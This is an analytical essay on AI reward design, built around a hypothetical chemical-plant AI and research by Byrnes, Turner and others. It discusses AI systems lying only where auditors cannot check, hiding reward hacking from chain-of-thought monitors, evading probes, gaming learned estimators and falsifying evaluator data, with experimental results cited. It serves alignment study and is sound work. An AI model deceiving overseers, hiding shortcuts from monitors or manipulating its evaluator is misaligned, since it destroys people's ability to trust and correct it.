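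The idea is attractive for teaching an AI never to kill humans because an AI can think about a death that has not happened. On its first day, the plant's AI may form the thought "someone dies here nine years from now". A calculator that could respond to that thought would not have to wait nine years for the outcome.

### Lying and getting caught lying

Byrnes calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. He named it after a school of psychology that, in caricature, refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. A non-behaviorist reward depends at least partly on what the AI is thinking.

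The two usual ways of designing a reward are both behaviorist. One rewards a result, such as a high score in a game. The other trains a reward model on examples of good and bad behavior, then uses it to score a language model's output. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that both will eventually produce an AI that acts cooperatively while looking for chances to do something its developers would never allow. He counts this as scheming even if no such chance comes.

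He argues that a behaviorist calculator can penalize only the lies it detects. The AI might learn from the penalties either that lying is bad or that getting caught lying is bad. The second lesson fits the rewards better, because undetected lies brought no penalty and often benefited the AI.

Suppose the plant's AI can save 0.1 units by reporting an inspection that never took place, and the calculator deducts 10 units for every false report that auditors catch. If they catch one in 20, the average penalty is 0.5 units per false report, and the AI learns to report honestly. But suppose that for one type of valve they catch only one in 1,000. The average penalty is then 0.01 units, a tenth of the gain, so the AI learns to lie only about that type. Raising the penalty above 100 units would fix this case, but no penalty would deter false reports that auditors can never check.

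If the calculator could detect the intention to deceive, it could penalize the lie whether or not an auditor ever found out.

### Objections to the argument

Developers could set traps called honeypots, which look like safe opportunities to misbehave, and penalize the AI for taking them. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the AI wants. Suppose guards repeatedly catch a prisoner trying to escape and punish him harshly. If a riot later leaves the gate open and a bus is waiting outside, he will still get on it. The punishments taught him which attempts fail, but he still wants to be free as much as ever. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check on an AI, but not as the main way to give it good goals.

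Learners pick up exceptions to a rule when the exceptions help to predict reward. Byrnes points out that MuZero can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. An AI could likewise learn "don't lie unless nobody will find out", even though "don't lie" is a simpler rule.

Christiano hopes for a reward function that gets smarter along with the AI. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants could stop small deceptions from growing into large ones, but he thinks they would always miss something, so the AI would still learn to avoid detection. A commenter replied that the assistants only have to be good enough that the AI can't exploit their mistakes systematically. The false reports at the plant support the commenter, since catching one in 20 was enough as long as the AI couldn't tell which reports the auditors would miss.

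Companies have trained language models on human feedback for years without producing models that want to launch coups. Byrnes answers that this kind of training is weak. Developers limit how far it can change a model, and most of the model's abilities come from imitation. He is less reassured by training on automatically checked answers, since models trained that way have often lied and cheated.

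The same discussion raised the point that if a reward covers only what the AI did over a limited period, training should favor seizing power only if doing so increases reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes doesn't think this limit would apply to a brain-like AI. His ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan, even though none of the boy's rewards came 30 years after the action that earned them.

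The commenter thought Byrnes had shown that scheming might happen, not that it was inevitable. That seems right, since Byrnes himself says the basic argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the strategy that would earn the most reward.

Another reader objected that an imperfect detector of bad thoughts has the same flaw as an imperfect detector of bad behavior, since the AI can learn to avoid setting it off. Byrnes partly agreed. He already thought that a curiosity reward, which is also non-behaviorist, makes an AI harder to align. Whether rewarding thoughts helps therefore depends on which thoughts the calculator rewards and how the detector is connected to the parts that learn.

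### How brains might reward a thought

Byrnes models that connection on the human brain. In *Reward function design*, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it vaporize a planet of happy aliens, so far away that nobody will ever find out. He would refuse because the thought of what happened to them would be immediately unpleasant. An AI with a behaviorist reward would not have that reason to refuse.

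In his theory, the hardwired steering subsystem issues the brain's rewards, but it has no concept of an alien, a colleague or a hidden spider. What connects it to learned concepts is a set of circuits that he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict something the steering subsystem is about to do, such as producing fear, laughter or goosebumps. With a spider, this would work as follows:

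1. A hardwired visual circuit detects a large spider in view, and the steering subsystem responds with fear and a negative reward.
2. A thought assessor learns to predict that response. It starts with inputs from many neurons in the learned parts of the brain, keeps the inputs that help and weakens the rest. It ends up relying on neurons that are active when the person is thinking about spiders.
3. Later, someone mentions that there is a spider under the bed. No spider is in view, but the same neurons become active, and the assessor predicts fear.
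4. The steering subsystem reacts to the prediction by issuing a real negative reward.

Closing your eyes no longer helps, because you still believe that the spider is there.

The value function could also generalize from visible spiders to hidden ones at first without any thought assessor. But hidden spiders would bring no penalty, so with further learning the value function would stop treating them as bad. Byrnes proposes that the generalization happens before the reward is computed, so the value function keeps receiving a penalty to learn from.

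The assessor itself could unlearn its response in the same way. Byrnes suggests that, for compassion, the brain has a learned detector of other people that updates only when hardwired cues, such as a face or a voice, indicate that somebody is present. The rest of the time, it still responds to thoughts about people but doesn't update. He thinks this is part of why most of us don't gradually learn to betray friends who are out of the room.

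Neuroscience supports some of this. According to Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which make up most of the steering subsystem. We would expect this if evolution had put many specialized circuits there. Other labs have found circuits in the hypothalamus that drive mice to seek company after isolation and that control when they mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning center, so even a small brain seems to use many training signals.

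None of these findings shows a thought assessor connecting a learned concept to an innate reward. Byrnes predicts that researchers will find the assessors mainly in a brain region called the extended striatum, and that there may be hundreds or thousands of them. But he hasn't fully worked out the biology or the algorithm, and according to Asterisk, testing the theory would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. We know from everyday life that a thought can be unpleasant, but how the brain makes it so is still conjecture.

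An engineer could copy the design before the neuroscience is settled. A detector trained on labeled videos of killings could serve as the thought assessor, if it picked out the right concept. The AI could then get a penalty for a plan it expected would kill someone, even if it had never killed anyone.

The calculator would still need a risk estimator to set the size of the penalty, because fear doesn't always match risk. Many people fear spiders more than driving, although driving is far more likely to kill them.

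### Honesty without the fear of getting caught

Copying human drives into an AI would not solve the problem if people are honest only because they imagine getting caught. Byrnes (2026) writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that when he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI capable enough to rule out getting caught would not picture this, so shame would not hold it back.

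On closer inspection, he found that fear did not explain his honesty very well. He worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, and he hardly minds annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct. He traces pride to an innate reward for being well thought of, which we can also get by imagining how someone we admire would see us. For example, people who know their friends like baggy jeans can feel a little proud when they put on a pair at home.

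Byrnes thinks this kind of pride could survive even when one side is far more powerful than the other, but only in certain setups. He doubts that rewarding an AI for a particular person's approval would be one of them, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He would rather start by giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he believes can grow into pride in telling people the truth. He admits that the plan is convoluted and that he doesn't fully understand the mechanism.

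### Scoring written reasoning

Language models often write their reasoning before they answer, so developers can score thoughts without any theory of the brain. If the plant's AI writes that skipping valve checks would free up the budget, the calculator can deduct points for that sentence.

Google did something like this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyzes the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

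If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A company that judged the model only by its wording would have thought it was improving greatly when it was getting worse.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the hacking-related terms stayed about as frequent as before. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, since a model can learn those from a flawed reward on its answers alone. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

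Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported much the same in 2025. When they penalized a model for openly planning to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating without writing about it.

Byrnes's argument about lies applies here almost unchanged, because a penalty for planning a shortcut looks the same as a penalty for writing down that you are planning one. Written reasoning is also model output, so rewarding it is, in a sense, still rewarding behavior. Models differ in how much control they have over their written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

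The company at the plant would do better to leave the AI's reasoning out of the reward and have someone read it. If the AI writes that it is deferring an inspection because no one will check, that sentence is more useful as a warning than as a reason to deduct points.

### Reading internal activity

The other option is to look at the network's internal activity, usually with a probe. A probe is a small model that learns to recognize a concept, such as "this statement is false", from that activity.

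Many safety researchers strongly oppose using probes in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 objection that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes agrees with both about today's language models. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes a related fear that the method will be too fragile to make an AI safe but will still break the tools auditors need to check whether it is scheming. The essay defends research on the subject anyway.

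The interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. It wants to break models into parts with known meanings, work out what each piece of training data would teach a model, and change what the model learns. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), its researchers Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to reward a language model for dealing with its own false statements.

They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, label the factual claims in answers written by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They then trained probes to reproduce those labels from the internal activity of a frozen copy of Gemma, which no longer learns. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model in training had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated how likely the response was to have resolved the problem, and this estimate was the central part of the reward. The rest depended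 on whether the response was readable and on topic.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, a figure that has three parts:

- Inserting the corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it accounted for 35 percentage points, because the model made fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer.
- The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points.
- The trained model accounted for 10 points by making fewer false claims without any help.

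These results relied on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not improve by saying less.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also better than Gemma's ratings of its own work at picking the best of 256 attempts, and their choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained information that its ratings did not. This is the main reason to hope that a probe could recognize a dangerous work order when the AI calls it safe.

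However, the probes that supplied the reward read only the frozen copy's activity as it processed what the model in training had written. Prasad and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the model in training could not raise its reward by changing its own internal activity, but they acknowledge that it might learn to evade even the frozen probes with more training. By Byrnes's definition, the reward is behaviorist because it depends only on text that the model produced. The experiment shows that internal features can be used to judge behavior accurately and with little compute, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the calculator rewarded the learner's own thoughts.

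At the plant, a similar probe could score every work order using almost no compute. But nobody can look up whether deferring an inspection will kill someone in nine years, the way Gemini could look up whether a statement about history or biology was true. The probe would therefore learn whatever the people or models labeling the orders believed.

### An AI has to think about deaths to prevent them

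If the calculator penalized every thought of a death, it would also penalize the thinking that prevents deaths, a problem that penalizing actions does not have. A safety engineer, for example, spends much of the working day imagining how people could die.

Even a tiny penalty could do this. The plant's AI issues 3,650 work orders in ten years. Suppose that to follow Plan A safely, the AI must ask how each order could kill somebody, and that the calculator deducts 0.01 units each time it asks. The AI then loses 36.5 units in total. Without the penalty, Plan A is worth only 7.9 units more than Plan B, so the AI earns more by following Plan B and never asking.

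So the designers have to separate several things that all involve the idea of a death.

| The AI is | At the plant | What a penalty teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Considering a death | "Could deferring this inspection kill someone?" | Not to ask |
| Predicting a death | "If I defer it, there is a 1% chance that someone dies" | To make lower predictions or none |
| Accepting the risk | "The chance is 1%, and I will defer it anyway" | To reject Plan B |
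| Intending a death | "I will defer it so that someone dies" | To reject murder, but not Plan B |

A detector that responded only to murderous intentions would never go off for an AI that follows Plan B, while 1,000 plants that followed the plan had about ten fatal accidents per decade. Intention separates murder from an accident, and this AI doesn't want anyone to die. It wants to save money, and it would be pleased if every valve held.

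The best target is the third row, where the AI predicts a risk and goes ahead anyway. A calculator would need to read whether the AI has adopted the plan and how likely the AI thinks a death is. It could then deduct 1,000 times that probability if the AI adopts the plan, and nothing if the AI rejects it. The deduction for Plan B would be 10 units, the same as the expected harm. An AI that imagined fatal accidents all day and then ordered every inspection would lose only 0.1 units, for Plan A's small remaining risk.

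The four cases in the table are harder to tell apart inside a network. A probe trained on the word "death" would respond to all four, and there may be no clear moment when an AI goes from considering a plan to adopting it. At the plant, the designers could count the plan as adopted when the AI issues the order.

### Wishful thinking

The penalty for accepting a risk depends on the AI's own prediction, so the AI can avoid the penalty by inspecting the valve or merely by coming to believe that the valve is fine. If its estimate for Plan B falls from 1% to 0.2%, it gets back 8 of the 10 units, even though the valve is as corroded as before.

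Byrnes described this danger in a 2021 essay, *Reward is not enough*. If a single reward signal trains a whole mind, including the part that forms beliefs, the mind will learn to believe whatever is pleasant. Someone who feels bad after opening a large bill might learn to spend less, but might equally learn to leave the envelope shut or misread the total.

His own approach depends on avoiding this. In his 2026 notes on human-like social drives, he corrects his earlier view that he would refuse to vaporize the aliens in large part because of the pauses in learning. He now thinks that pauses alone would produce phobias and risk aversion, and that the reward has to be for the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy. But rewarding a belief gives the learner a reason to acquire it whether or not it is true.

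The remedy in *Reward is not enough* is to train different parts of the system on different signals. The world model learns only from its prediction errors, while reward trains the value function. In February 2026, Byrnes applied the same idea to thought detectors in a defense of interpretability in training. The detector reads the AI's beliefs and affects the reward, and the reward changes what the AI wants. Because reward never directly changes the beliefs, it puts no direct pressure on the AI to represent them in a form the detector can't read.

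Suppose the AI has inspected a valve and found it corroded. If reward trained its beliefs, it might learn to classify the corrosion as dirt. Training the world model separately from reward prevents this here, because the model is still trained to predict next week's gauge readings, and a false belief about the corrosion would make those predictions worse.

It works less well before the inspection, because reward still trains the AI's decisions about what to look at and think about. If thoughts about corrosion tend to end in a penalty, the AI can learn to think about something else, and it will then have no belief about the valve, true or false. People do this too. Byrnes writes that we constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, largely according to which feels better.

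A week after publishing his defense, he added a correction saying that if the AI happens upon a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, reward will make it repeat that plan, even though reward did not create it. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training in a language model.

Designers could extend the remedy by adding a separate reward for any inspection that improves the AI's predictions, whether the news is good or bad. Finding corrosion would then earn as much reward as ruling it out, which would counteract the temptation not to look. But this would also reward curiosity, with the drawbacks Byrnes has warned about, and an AI rewarded for learning how valves fail would have some reason to let one fail.

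Separate training can't supply missing evidence either. Under Plan B, 99 in 100 plants have no deaths, so prediction errors will seldom correct a world model that underestimates that plan's risk.

The remedy may not be possible in a language model. Byrnes says that brains, unlike language models, store and update beliefs and desires separately. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which restricts a training update to chosen parts of a network. Rewards based on a probe would then change only the parts responsible for desires. The commenter added that such parts may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.

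With any architecture, developers also have to decide how long the detector should keep learning. If they keep updating it with new labels, the AI will eventually reach situations that the people doing the labeling misjudge, and the detector will learn their mistakes. If they stop, the AI's concepts will change and the detector will no longer match them. Suppose the plant's developers freeze the detector in year 2, when the AI has a single concept for everyone on the site. By year 5, the AI may have separate concepts for employees and contractors, and the detector may respond only to the concept for employees. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but he leans toward continuing to update because that already happens with people.

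## What optimizing against the estimate does, and what the AI comes to want

Whether a calculator scores plans or thoughts, it gives the AI a risk estimate to lower. The AI can lower it by making the plant safer or by finding cases where the estimator is wrong. It can find such cases without intending to cheat, just by comparing many plans and picking the one that looks safest.

### The optimizer's curse

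Suppose a company estimates the value of several investments and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the company should expect that investment to be worth less than estimated, even if its estimates are right on average. Picking the highest estimate favors investments the company overestimated as well as good ones.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is worth exactly 0 and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is about 0.85 among three options and about 2 among 30.

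At the chemical plant, the AI looks for low risks rather than high values. Suppose it finds 100 variants of Plan B, each deferring a different set of inspections. Each variant earns 12 units and has a true risk of 1%. The estimator is typically off by a factor of three in either direction. More exactly, its errors in the base-10 logarithm of the risk are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

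The lowest of 100 such estimates is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the truth. That is 1.25 on the logarithmic scale, so the chosen variant looks about 18 times (10^1.25) safer than it is, with an estimated risk of 0.056%. The calculator scores it at 11.4, well above Plan A's 9.9, although its true value is 2.

| Variants compared | How much safer the chosen one typically looks than it is |
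|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 6 times |
| 100 | 18 times |
| 1,000 | 42 times |
| 10,000 | 84 times |

Each variant has a 9% chance of getting an estimate below 0.21%, low enough to beat Plan A, so at least one of 100 variants almost certainly will. A veto at 0.1% would still let at least one of the 100 through about 90% of the time.

Real plans differ in how dangerous they are, and Smith and Winkler confirm in a 2007 correction to their simulations that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options spread apart. If a few plans are much safer than the rest, the lowest estimate will more often belong to one of them.

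### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. For the plant, let m be the average logarithm of the risk for plans of this kind, τ the standard deviation of the true values around m, and σ the standard deviation of the estimator's errors. If both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

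If true risks vary as much as the errors do, the fraction is one half. A variant that looks 18 times safer than the usual 1% is then probably only about 4 times safer. Its corrected risk is about 0.24%, which is too high to beat Plan A. If all the variants have the same true risk, τ is 0 and the corrected risk is 1% for every variant, whatever its estimate.

The correction depends on choosing m and τ sensibly, and a reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* complained that it isn't obvious how to do that. Without accident records, the company would have to guess them.

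Another reader pointed out that the correction often leaves the ranking unchanged. If the estimates are equally uncertain for every plan, the top plan's score falls, but it usually stays on top. The correction matters most when the AI compares a familiar plan with many unfamiliar ones, such as Plan A with 100 new ways of skipping inspections.

The company could also check the winning plan with a second estimator whose errors are unrelated to the first's. Since the AI didn't choose the plan for its score on the second estimator, that score isn't biased in the plan's favor. The second estimator would have a 91% chance of putting the risk above 0.21% and exposing the mistake. But this works only as long as the second estimator isn't used in the search. If the AI learns which plans pass both checks, it will start to favor plans whose risk both estimators underestimate.

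### What happens when an AI trains against a learned judge

Each round of training makes an AI's high-scoring behavior more common, so over many rounds the AI can move towards behavior that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this for language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. When they simply picked the best of several answers, the large model's score roughly followed the formula

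d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and optimizing further makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results but didn't remove the problem.

The usual countermeasure is to penalize the AI for moving too far from a trusted model, typically one trained only to predict what people would write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents, and proves it for the case where the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person's behavior.

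A predictor like the trusted model can't rule out behavior just because it has never seen it. If the trusted model gives an odd action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for taking that action is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 7, which a large enough reward outweighs. In a situation no plant manager has ever faced, the trusted model may give a disastrous order about the same probability as a sensible one. Both orders would then carry about the same penalty, so it would offer no protection against the disastrous one.

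Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model by reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem is relevant in practice, though they say current systems are too weak to show it exactly. They suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do", which would rule out an action if there is any real doubt about whether the trusted person would take it.

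### A theorem about outcomes and catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI about human preferences to make it safe. In their model, the designer's true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The AI receives an imperfect substitute for this reward, knows exactly how the world works, and picks the policy that maximizes the substitute.

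Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained robot with a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary reward. The untrained robot moves at random and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to get its reward. The researchers call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

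Their first theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the substitute must contain about the true reward if the AI is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward. It typically grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The probability p is the chance that a capable AI would achieve a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in, for the outcome where that average is highest. The designer has to divide by p because any particular safe outcome may be impossible, so the AI needs a list of about 1/p alternatives.

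The theorem doesn't show that the required information is always out of reach. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and maximizing an arbitrary reward gets at most about 0.001, so that D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is much less than the text that language models train on. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They think specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that there might be millions or billions of alternatives. But nobody has measured D or p for a real system.

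The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, so p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups could be as hard to reach as single outcomes. But if a broad group such as "the plant runs as usual and nobody dies" were almost always within reach, p would be close to 1 and the bound in the example would shrink to about 4 bits.

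Their example is similar to the chemical plant. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but there are too many tricks to list in advance.

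A third theorem is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, some substitute reward combined with some limit on how hard the AI optimizes it does better than an ignorant policy. The theorem doesn't specify what that limit is.

All three results concern rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. They don't cover a calculator that rates the work orders themselves, or one that designers keep correcting while the AI works. But they would apply if an AI trained on such ratings came to want some outcome of its own, such as a low reading on the estimator, and pursued it with enough skill.

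### The case against an AI that wants good evaluations

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks developers should not try to build an AI whose goal is a high evaluation, however good the evaluator. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers want the AI to care about something in the world, such as the workers' lives, so they build an evaluator that estimates how well each plan protects them.
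2. An AI that wants high evaluations cares about the workers only as far as protecting them raises the score.
3. A capable AI can come up with an enormous number of plans, and any evaluator that people could build will badly overrate some of them.
4. The AI has a reason to look for exactly those plans, since they get the highest scores.
5. The evaluator must therefore withstand an AI that is trying to fool it and keeps getting smarter, so the two parts of the system work against each other.

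Turner would rather have an AI that cares about the workers directly. Such an AI also has to estimate risks, and its estimates will sometimes be wrong, but it gains nothing by fooling itself. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* argues that the AI uses its values to guide its search for plans instead of searching for whatever plan scores highest on them, so the values don't have to hold up against plans chosen to exploit their flaws. An AI that can reflect on its own thinking would try to avoid plans that exploit flaws in its judgment.

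Turner argues that problems start when getting a good evaluation becomes the aim, which does not rule out every use of scores. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best is using an evaluation to choose, but their aim is still whatever the plans are for.

Critics asked how developers are supposed to give an AI the right values directly. If developers mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the AI for it, the AI may learn to value pictures of diamonds. It would then pursue them as hard as another AI would pursue a high score. On this view, Turner compares a flawed evaluator with perfectly instilled values, when both are likely to have flaws.

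The critics also argued that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular AI can't exploit its mistakes. It could examine all the reasoning behind a plan, or even the AI's whole training history. One commenter replied on Turner's behalf that the developers may describe the wrong goal, and that evaluation adds a second gap because the AI may pursue the evaluation instead of the goal. The answer was that the sizes of the gaps matter more than their number, and that the tools for closing one would largely close the other.

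Turner's argument is convincing about an AI that already wants high scores. It is a much weaker argument against using an evaluator in training, which Turner does not claim to rule out. The plant's calculator can reward plans for a low estimated risk without the AI ever wanting a low estimate. Whether the AI comes to want one depends on what it learns from the rewards.

### Improving the estimator along with the AI

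If an AI becomes too capable for its evaluator to judge, the obvious response is to improve the evaluator too. The evaluator could even reject any plan that would make the AI much more capable without also improving the evaluator.

How well this works depends on the kind of errors the estimator makes. With the random errors of the worked case, its accuracy only has to improve fairly modestly as the AI compares more variants. In a typical search, the best-looking variant won't beat Plan A if the estimator understates that variant's risk by a factor of 4.8 or less. That allows typical errors of a factor of 1.9 if the AI compares 100 variants, 1.5 if it compares 10,000, and 1.4 if it compares a million.

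Rare but complete failures are a much bigger problem. Suppose the estimator is excellent for nearly all plans, but one plan in 100,000 is deadly and gets a risk estimate of zero. An AI that looks at 100 plans at random has a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan. An AI that looks at a million will almost certainly find one and rank it first. Better average accuracy doesn't prevent this. The designers would have to find and remove the failures faster than the AI finds them, and an AI that understands how the estimator works doesn't have to search at random.

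For disasters that have never happened, the company also has no results it can use to improve the estimator. The AI can then keep getting better at finding low estimates while the wrong ones go uncorrected.

### Goals that fit the same rewards

Suppose the estimator has been accurate throughout training and has given the plant's AI high rewards for safe plans. The AI could have learned at least three goals. It might want fewer deaths, a lower number from the estimator, or plans that resemble the ones that were rewarded. All three would have earned the same rewards, so we can't tell from its training record which one it has. The goals would lead the AI to choose different plans only when something changes.

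| New situation | Wants fewer deaths | Wants a lower number | Wants plans like the approved ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator overlooks a corroded valve that the AI has noticed | Inspects the valve | Defers the inspection | Treats it like similar valves in approved plans |
| A new alarm would save lives, but the estimator ignores alarms | Installs it | Saves the money | Probably leaves it out |
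| The AI gets access to the estimator's data | Keeps the data accurate | Falsifies the data | Leaves the data alone |

The second goal is the most dangerous, because the AI becomes a threat as soon as it can influence the estimator. The third is safer in familiar conditions but offers no help in new ones. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an AI learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations.

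### Whether training produces a reward maximizer

Turner and Byrnes disagree about which kind of goal to expect. Turner holds that reward is not the optimization target. In the comments on *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, he explains that a positive reward strengthens whatever patterns in the network led to it, while a negative reward weakens them. An AI rewarded for inspecting valves while thinking about the crew may come to care about the crew. It need not care about the reward, just as a baby who learns to reach for juice wants the juice rather than the reward that reinforced the reaching.

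Byrnes expects a capable system that learns mainly from reward to become ruthless. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he compares the learning algorithm to a river flowing to the sea. Each update brings the value function a little closer to the actual rewards, including those the programmers gave by mistake. If they block one route, the algorithm will tend to find another.

He makes a related argument about language models in *Foom & Doom 2*. Imitating human text gives a model mostly friendly behavior that stays friendly, a little friendly behavior that would turn ruthless given the opportunity, and a lot of incoherent or grumpy behavior. Training on human feedback removes much of the last kind but can't separate the first two, because they look the same. Training on automatically checked answers then selects for success by any means, which he thinks favors the kind that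 would turn ruthless. He calls this picture oversimplified.

Byrnes and Turner agree that an AI can have goals that conflict with its reward function, as people do when they avoid addictive drugs, and that an AI can learn bad goals. They mainly disagree about what happens when training goes on for a long time.

Several experiments could help settle it. Researchers could train many copies of an agent on the same rewards but give each copy the tasks in a different order. The result would support Turner if the copies ended up with lastingly different goals, and Byrnes if they all converged on whatever earns the most reward. Late in training, researchers could also introduce a new way to cheat and see whether agents with more training take it up more readily. Finally, they could tell an agent that the calculator has changed, without giving it any rewards from the new version. An agent that wants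 reward should change its behavior at once, and one that wants to protect the crew should not.

Much of the evidence on cheating fits both views. In the programming experiment with Gemini, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, and those tests had earned it rewards. Turner would say that the rewards strengthened a habit, while Byrnes would say that the model was learning to maximize its score. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to study how agents act in situations where they haven't yet been rewarded.

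### Training for too long and stopping too soon

If continued training would fit an AI's desires to the calculator's mistakes, developers might stop training early. Byrnes calls too much fitting over-sculpting and too little under-sculpting, and thinks both are dangerous.

Deferring an inspection at the plant usually saves 0.1 units, and the estimator deducts 0.5 for the added risk, so the AI learns to value deferrals at −0.4. Suppose the estimator misjudges one type of valve and deducts only 0.01, so that deferring its inspection earns a reward of 0.09. At first the AI values these deferrals at −0.4 too, because it generalizes from the others. If each deferral moves the value a tenth of the remaining way to 0.09, the value becomes positive after 17 deferrals. From then on the AI prefers to defer these inspections, because it has learned this value from the estimator's mistaken rewards.

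Developers could prevent this by stopping changes to what the AI wants before the seventeenth deferral. The AI could still learn about the world. Byrnes thinks it would lose fairly little ability, since it could still plan with the desires it already has.

But he considers a simple stopping date too crude. It would work if the AI learned the right goal first and the mistakes later, but he doubts that learning happens in that order. An AI may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to be honest, because getting caught immediately affects how people react. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong goal.

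Developers could instead choose the goal themselves. They would look inside the AI for a concept such as "human flourishing", turn it into a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from growing as strong. Byrnes proposed such a plan in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it.

Stopping training early makes the AI's goals hard to predict, because they may depend on the order of its lessons or on its random starting weights. If training runs to completion, developers can at least read the reward function and ask what would maximize it. Byrnes regards this unpredictability as the smaller problem.

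The larger problem is that human concepts are vague, and a new situation can fit a concept in some ways but not others. Suppose the plant's AI has a fixed desire never to kill anyone, learned from accidents with identifiable victims. It then invents a process that exposes 10 million people to a one-in-a-million risk each of fatal cancer. About ten people will die, and nobody will ever know which ten. The process resembles killing in some ways and ordinary pollution in others. An AI that can no longer update its desires might decide almost at random whether this counts as killing, refuse to act at all, or develop a new concept for such cases and not care about that concept.

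Byrnes says people handle such questions better because they can consult their moral feelings each time. When we ask whether something is an example of human flourishing, we are largely asking whether it seems good to us. He thinks this misleads us into believing that an AI will get the right answers from the concept alone, even though it has no such feelings to consult.

A commenter objected that language models already reason quite well about strange moral cases, using intuitions from their training text. The commenter also thought that much of morality comes from culture instead of instinct, since for most of history people lived beside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. Byrnes replied to the first point that strange cases from science fiction aren't really new to a model that has read so much of it, but that truly new cases will come up, just as today's world would have been new to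 an ancient Egyptian.

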